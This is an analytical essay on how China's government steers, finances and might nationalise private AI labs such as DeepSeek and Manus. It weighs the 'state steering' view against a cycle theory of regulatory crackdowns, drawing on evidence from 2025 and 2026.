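Regulators also need the companies' knowledge. The CAC has long experience of censorship but limited technical expertise, and it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one regulation. This was already true during the crackdown. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with the more neutral "deep synthesis", and in January 2022 the CAC used Tencent's term in a draft regulation. Tencent may have regretted the proposal, because the CAC also adopted a broader definition that covered AI-generated text. But the episode shows that companies could influence the rules even while the state was tightening control, which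 the cycle theory somewhat obscures.

### Why seizing a lab could backfire

Triolo thinks Beijing has the power to nationalise its AI labs overnight, as many people in Washington assume, but would probably damage them by doing so. A leading lab needs excellent engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and the freedom to try new designs. If a state takeover drove out the best people or led managers to work mainly for the approval of officials, the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

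Triolo's evidence for this is mostly indirect. Chinese policy documents emphasise better pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials know they cannot get good models just by ordering companies to build them. But China has run successful strategic programmes under direct state control, including its nuclear weapons programme. Triolo answers that AI is a different kind of industry, in which many private companies compete and sell to the whole economy. That seems right for now, but it would be less convincing if one lab pulled far ahead or if the most important uses became military.

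Triolo calls the alternative "state steering", in which officials can make a private lab serve national purposes "without changing the nameplate on the door". The government's tools already include security reviews, data rules, model registration and informal instructions to companies. Officials can also decide who gets computing power, buy from companies that follow the government's priorities, and bring those companies into projects with state-owned enterprises.

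Beijing would consider harder measures, in Triolo's view, under five conditions:

1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable while the company resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or the spread of politically sensitive information beyond the censors' control.
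3. A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold in capability while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's. Triolo thinks this may be the most important condition.
5. The state loses control over computing power, perhaps because labs use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways it considers unacceptable.

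Even then, Triolo expects officials to start with stricter licensing, mandatory government access to models, limits on overseas use and direct orders. They would take formal ownership only if those measures failed or a company had become both central and unmanageable.

Only the first condition closely resembles the fear that a private company will become a rival power. Under the other four, the state might take over a company that had always been loyal. A founder who avoided Jack Ma's mistakes could still lose the company to nationalisation because of an American breakthrough or a crisis over Taiwan.

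### The state as shareholder, regulator and customer

Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, studied how this works inside fifteen companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. Their study, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), is a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute. They collected the state's shareholdings as of 16 December 2024 by hand from annual reports, company websites and official announcements. They also read corporate constitutions and government contracts, and interviewed a few people in the industry.

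State shareholding averaged 6.17 percent across the fifteen companies. Ten had none, while the state owned 41.6 percent of the surveillance company Hikvision. Without Hikvision, the average falls to about 3.6 percent.

These figures probably understate the state's presence. Cheng and Lim usually counted shares in the listed parent company, which leaves out golden shares in subsidiaries. For example, they record no state equity in Tencent, though they report that a fund controlled by the CAC bought a small stake in one of its subsidiaries. The list of champions is also old. It includes several facial recognition companies but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so it is weak evidence about who owns the labs that now matter most.

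Cheng and Lim are more persuasive on how much influence a small stake can bring. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of iFlytek, a speech recognition company. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a committee on long-term strategy with at least one director nominated by the subsidiary. At the insurer Ping An, the head of a state investment company with 5.29 percent of the shares sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported that it had adopted all the members' suggestions.

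Local governments often use money to persuade the companies they regulate. Officials' careers depend partly on economic results, so cities compete for AI companies. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models. Cities may also regulate companies lightly. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis although China had no national law on who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and drew new attention to safety.

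The state is much stricter as a customer. Other researchers had suggested that Chinese AI companies improve their products with data from government surveillance contracts. Cheng and Lim found a contract that required Yitu, a facial recognition company, to give railway police its custom source code, return their data and delete its copies. Huawei faced a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if it kept data from a cloud project in Sichuan. These are only two contracts, and Cheng and Lim accept that officials may share data informally.

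Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Companies clearly bargain with local governments and gain from it, but this does not show what would happen if a company refused something the central leadership really wanted.

State investment has since moved closer to the leading labs. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) describes a national AI fund that began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). By June 2026 the fund was reportedly finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Zhang thinks the purpose is to coordinate DeepSeek with the rest of China's AI industry, above all with Huawei, whose chips DeepSeek's V4 models can reportedly use. If DeepSeek's popular open models run well on Chinese chips, more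 developers will want those chips.

This coordination sometimes sets the labs back. Lawfare reports that after Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than anything they could get at home. Officials wanted the labs to buy from Chinese chipmakers instead. Beijing needs its AI labs, but it was willing to slow them down to depend less on American suppliers.

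### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and the private economy law

On 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Xi told them that the party's basic policy towards private business would not change, and called for an end to arbitrary fines and inspections. Investors studied the guest list, and Baidu's shares fell after its founder, Robin Li, did not appear in the television footage.

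The national legislature's standing committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April, and it took effect on 20 May. It is China's first national law specifically about private business. It promises private companies equal treatment and fair access to markets, and requires them to support the party's leadership. Triolo cites it as confirmation that private companies remain an important part of the economy.

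Both events fit the view that Beijing wanted private companies' help, but neither limited the leadership's power much. The law may protect a company from a city government that invents fines to cover its debts, but it did not give the owners of Manus a way to appeal when the NDRC cancelled their sale to Meta a year later.

### Whether companies obey out of fear

The main objection to the steering view is that the government can use gentle methods because companies learned from the crackdown what happens to those who resist. Ma's presence at the meeting, for example, could reassure the other guests, but it could also remind them of what had happened to Ant. Kevin Xu's description of cautious founders supports this objection, and so does some of Cheng and Lim's own account. They write that companies follow state priorities through "internalized awareness of political expectations", without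 needing formal instructions, which is also how frightened companies would behave.

Defenders of the steering view can reply that fear explains why companies obey but not why the government makes concessions. Baidu lobbied against the CAC's draft rules in 2023, even though regulators had fined Didi less than a year earlier and still had Ant's case open. The government then changed the rules. Officials also offer money, computing power and some freedom, because they cannot frighten engineers into inventing a better model.

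The reply is fairly strong, but the concessions covered only certain subjects. Companies and scholars argued about whether developers could guarantee true data or retrain a model in time. The final rules still required output to reflect socialist values and banned content that challenged the party's rule. Baidu and the government both wanted Chinese chatbots on the market soon, so they mostly disagreed about how to do that. A better test would be a case in which a leading lab refused an order on something the party considered vital, but neither Triolo nor Singer and Sheehan describe one.

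## Where the two views part, and what the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

No leading Chinese AI lab has openly refused an order of that kind, so the evidence for choosing between the two views is indirect. The views differ on three questions: whether Beijing intervened in 2026 to limit private companies or to keep foreigners out, whether it wants less private capital in AI or wants to choose where the capital goes, and who gains power when a private company loses it.

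### Private companies or foreigners

The best-known interventions of 2026 concerned Manus, American investors, travel and exports. In each case people, money or technology were about to cross a border, which suggests that Beijing was mainly worried about foreign access. The evidence that the party fears private rivals would be much stronger if Beijing had also acted against a lab for growing too large inside China.

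Chinese regulators do not seem to have fined an AI lab, split one up or stopped one from growing at home because of its size. Public reporting shows no such case, though officials may have given private warnings, since much of what they tell companies never reaches the press.

The antitrust regulator did act against other companies. China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026) reports that the regulator fined the travel company Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan (about $776 million) for a monopoly in online hotel bookings. By September, its Beijing branch was also investigating four booking platforms, including units of Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan. At the same time, Alibaba was planning to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat AI, which builds data and tests for training models, and expected Tencent to take part. The report mentions no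 objection to that deal, though an official who feared Alibaba's growing power in AI might have challenged it first.

Enforcement aimed at AI itself also increased in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the increase to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. Neither set of rules depends much on a developer's size.

Meanwhile, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent. Some press accounts put the figure as high as $15 billion. It would be one of the largest private funding rounds ever for an AI company, and Tencent was one of the first companies that regulators fined in the crackdown.

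Those who think the party fears private rivals can reply that no lab is strong enough yet to be worth stopping. The market is crowded, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three more large companies, which it likens to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have begun developing their own language models. While so many companies compete, officials can replace one that resists. Both views therefore predict that Beijing would not limit the labs' size for now, so the absence of penalties does little to show which is right. It does count against the stronger claim that the party acts early.

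If regulators changed their minds, they could use an existing legal argument. In a 2026 article, Wang Lei, a law professor in Beijing, argues that large technology companies control the data and computing power that generative AI needs, and can keep newcomers out by restricting access to both. Wang does not propose breaking up the companies, and instead recommends that they partly regulate themselves in cooperation with the antitrust authorities, a much milder approach than regulators took with Alibaba in 2021.

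A case involving only Chinese investors, staff and customers would be the best test. If Beijing forced such a lab to sell a division or stop expanding, foreign access could not explain it. If officials restrict staff and exports at state-owned labs as tightly as at private ones, the restrictions are probably about the technology, not ownership. The travel limits applied to state employees first, so the evidence currently favours foreign access as the main motive.

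### Less capital or better-placed capital

Since 2025, officials have repeatedly warned against excessive investment in AI, in language that can recall 2020. In August 2025 Zhang Kailin of the NDRC promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", Fortune reported. Zhang was objecting to provinces copying one another's projects, not to the disorderly expansion of capital, and wanted each province to build on its own strengths. Xi had made the same point that summer when he asked whether it made sense for every province to develop the same industries, according to Xinhua's *Blazing a high-quality development path suited to local conditions* (2026). At the August briefing the NDRC also promised more support for private companies, in the hope of finding more "dark horses" like DeepSeek.

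Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, writes that China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Developers proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects have since been scrapped.

Leia Wang, who interviewed investors in China, thinks the government itself caused much of this. When Beijing names a priority, provinces direct their investment funds towards it and private investors follow. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results quickly. The government has campaigned against the resulting price wars without much success, and may not want to end them completely. Competition among the labs cut the price of API access to their models by more than 90 percent,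 which helped spread AI through the economy.

The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the most authoritative warning on 9 October 2026, in their joint *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). "New quality productive forces" is Xi's term for growth led by innovation. The two bodies told local authorities not to pursue size for its own sake or inflate bubbles, and threatened punishment for blind investment that causes major losses. Reuters interpreted the threat as aimed at officials in *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). At an NDRC briefing on the guidelines eleven days later, Ren Zhongbao, an official in its innovation department, gave parts of the hydrogen industry, not AI, as an example of overheated investment, China National Radio reported.

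The same guidelines call in general terms for stronger antitrust enforcement and better governance of AI. They also encourage venture capital and support share offerings and mergers by good technology companies. They do not use the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital", and no official seems to have publicly applied it to AI companies elsewhere. Its absence is weak evidence, because the phrase could easily appear in a provincial speech or an internal document. Xi's traffic lights were for all capital, so the doctrine covers AI labs in principle even if nobody mentions them.

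The remarks closest to the original doctrine were about debt. On 3 November Xiao Yuanqi, the deputy head of China's financial regulator, told a conference in Hong Kong that money was pouring into technology and its leading firms, "potentially fueling excessively rapid expansion". AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026) shows that he meant AI investment worldwide. His concern was that this investment increased borrowing and credit risk and made loans more expensive for traditional industries, not that private companies were defying the state.

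Still, Ant's troubles also started with worries about credit and ended with Ma losing control of the company. Financial regulators can limit private power while pursuing a purely financial goal, and the party may welcome the result. For the labs, much depends on how they raise money and who loses it if they fail.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, covers 13 listed companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, the state telecom operators and two AI labs. It projects that their spending on AI infrastructure will roughly double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. American companies were spending around $800 billion in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu's combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

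American companies have covered similar shortfalls largely by selling bonds. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and selling shares, so Rhodium thinks their expansion will probably depend on the stock market. It expects state money to keep going mainly to chips and less to the labs.

Beijing could therefore slow the labs considerably by refusing to let them list, but it made listing easier. In June 2026 Wu Qing, the head of the securities regulator, announced that developers of large models could list on Shanghai's STAR market under a standard for companies without profits. Ant had planned to list on the same market. Inside Telecom's *Beijing Vows to Punish AI Stock Hype* (2026) reports that Wu also promised to punish market manipulation, insider trading and companies that exaggerated their AI work to raise their share price. An index of Chinese AI shares had risen nearly 30 percent that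 year, compared with roughly 6 percent for the wider market.

So far, Beijing has been directing capital in AI much more than reducing it. Future penalties against idle data centres, many of which local governments encouraged, would suggest that officials mainly dislike waste, while penalties against successful labs would suggest that they mainly fear private power.

### The cycle theory in 2026

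Singer and Sheehan's theory links tighter control to technological confidence and a strong economy. By that theory, the two factors still favored opposite policies in 2026, with technological progress favoring tighter control and slow growth favoring looser control. In July, Moonshot announced a powerful model, Kimi K3, which alarmed policymakers in Washington. But the economy grew by only 4.5 percent in the third quarter, according to China Briefing.

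Control over travel, foreign money and technology transfer tightened anyway, which fits the suspicion that the leaders care more about their view of China's technology than about growth. The leaders' language also changed. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a speech to scientists on 8 July in which Xi's tone shifted from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month, Xi spoke of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that she knew of no earlier case of Xi mentioning that danger for AI specifically.

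In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicts more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China lagged, but paid it more attention once Chinese models approached the frontier.

Lu's explanation leads to the same prediction as the cycle theory but for a different reason. In the cycle theory, China's leaders tighten control when they feel secure enough to do so. In Lu's account, they tighten it because better models bring greater risks and because they want other countries to take them seriously on safety. They could have either motive even if they felt quite insecure about American technology, as their alarm over Mythos suggests they did.

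The theory explains financing policy less well, because Beijing opened the STAR market to loss-making labs while it was tightening control over their foreign ties. Technological confidence could plausibly have produced the security measures and a weak economy the easier financing, but a theory that allows some kinds of control to tighten while others loosen can explain almost any year. A fairer test would come if growth recovered while Chinese models stayed near the frontier. Both influences would then favour control, so if the theory is right, the government would also become stricter about listings and domestic funding.

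### Who gains the power that companies lose

Xi's doctrine requires capital to serve national goals under the party's leadership, whereas a government that breaks up a monopoly normally hopes that several independent companies will replace it. Under the doctrine, a company can lose some of its freedom without its competitors gaining any.

*China's Economic Grand Strategy*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu, describes a financial system that aims at "control without ownership". In March 2023 the party created two commissions, one for finance and one for science and technology, which rank above the government's ministries. The commissions set priorities, and the ministries and regulators act on them by listing favoured companies and providing cheaper financing.

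A central bank programme from April 2022, the month of Xi's study session on capital, shows how this works:

1. Two ministries choose technology companies that meet their criteria and send the list to 21 banks.
2. Each bank decides whether to lend to a company on the list, and bears the loss if the company cannot repay.
3. After lending, the bank can borrow 60 percent of the loan from the central bank at 1.75 percent interest.

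On a loan of 100 million yuan, a bank would borrow 60 million from the central bank at 1.75 percent. If the other 40 million cost it 2.85 percent, the central bank's usual one-year rate at the time, its average cost would be 2.19 percent. Liu calculates that the saving of 0.66 percentage points equalled about a third of an average bank's lending margin. The programme started with a limit of 200 billion yuan, which the central bank later raised to 400 billion. By 2026 the programme's successor, which also covers equipment upgrades, had a limit of 1.2 trillion yuan, enough to support 2 trillion yuan of loans.

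Officials decide which companies get on the list, so a company that wants cheap credit has a reason to do what they favour. The government can influence companies this way without ordering banks to lend or owning the borrowers.

State money matters even more in venture capital. By Leia Wang's figures, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new money for venture funds in 2024, after many foreign investors had left. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a date for going public. The founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of those deals. A founder who owes money to a fund financed largely by the state probably cannot defy the state, even if it owns little of the company.

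Supporters of the steering view can fairly say that the party has not acquired everything these companies have. Banks can still reject companies on the list, the labs compete hard with one another, and their engineers have knowledge that no commission has. The party has gained more say over the industry's purpose while leaving many separate companies to develop the models. The case for calling this a dispersal of power would be stronger if a lab that ignored national priorities could still raise money and grow without official favour, but no leading lab has clearly tried.

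### Whether DeepSeek's growth is orderly

No official has published an assessment of DeepSeek against the criteria that Jiang Zhaohui and Zheng proposed at the State Council's think tank in 2022. The following comparison is therefore an inference from their wording, and it presents arguments that an official could make but none has made.

| Sign of disorder | How DeepSeek could fail the test | How the same conduct could pass |
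|---|---|---|
| Departing from national policy goals | It lets foreigners download advanced Chinese models | Its models can reportedly run on Huawei's chips, and their popularity increases demand for those chips |
| Raising barriers to competitors | With $12 billion, it can outspend smaller labs on chips and staff | China needs a lab that can compete with American spending |
| Moving into an unrelated industry | It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer | Money moved from financial trading into a technology that the state wants |
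| Selling shares at inflated prices | Investors may pay far more than its revenue justifies | They are supplying the long-term capital that the October guidelines call for |

The think tank's other main test, whether a company expands to evade regulation, is easier to apply. DeepSeek reportedly registered its open releases under the new export procedure in October, so it seems to be complying. The four tests in the table depend much more on what the leadership wants from AI at the time.

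If an American fund led DeepSeek's round with the same amount at the same valuation, DeepSeek would be no larger and its models would be no different. But the deal would fall under the think tank's warning about alliances with foreign capital, and it would need explicit approval under the guidance officials reportedly gave in April. Manus's case was similar. It lost its American buyer but, according to Peng, had secured $500 million in new funding by October.

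A company can also lose approval without changing what it does. Platform companies had grown for years with little interference from regulators before the party decided that some of that growth was disorderly.
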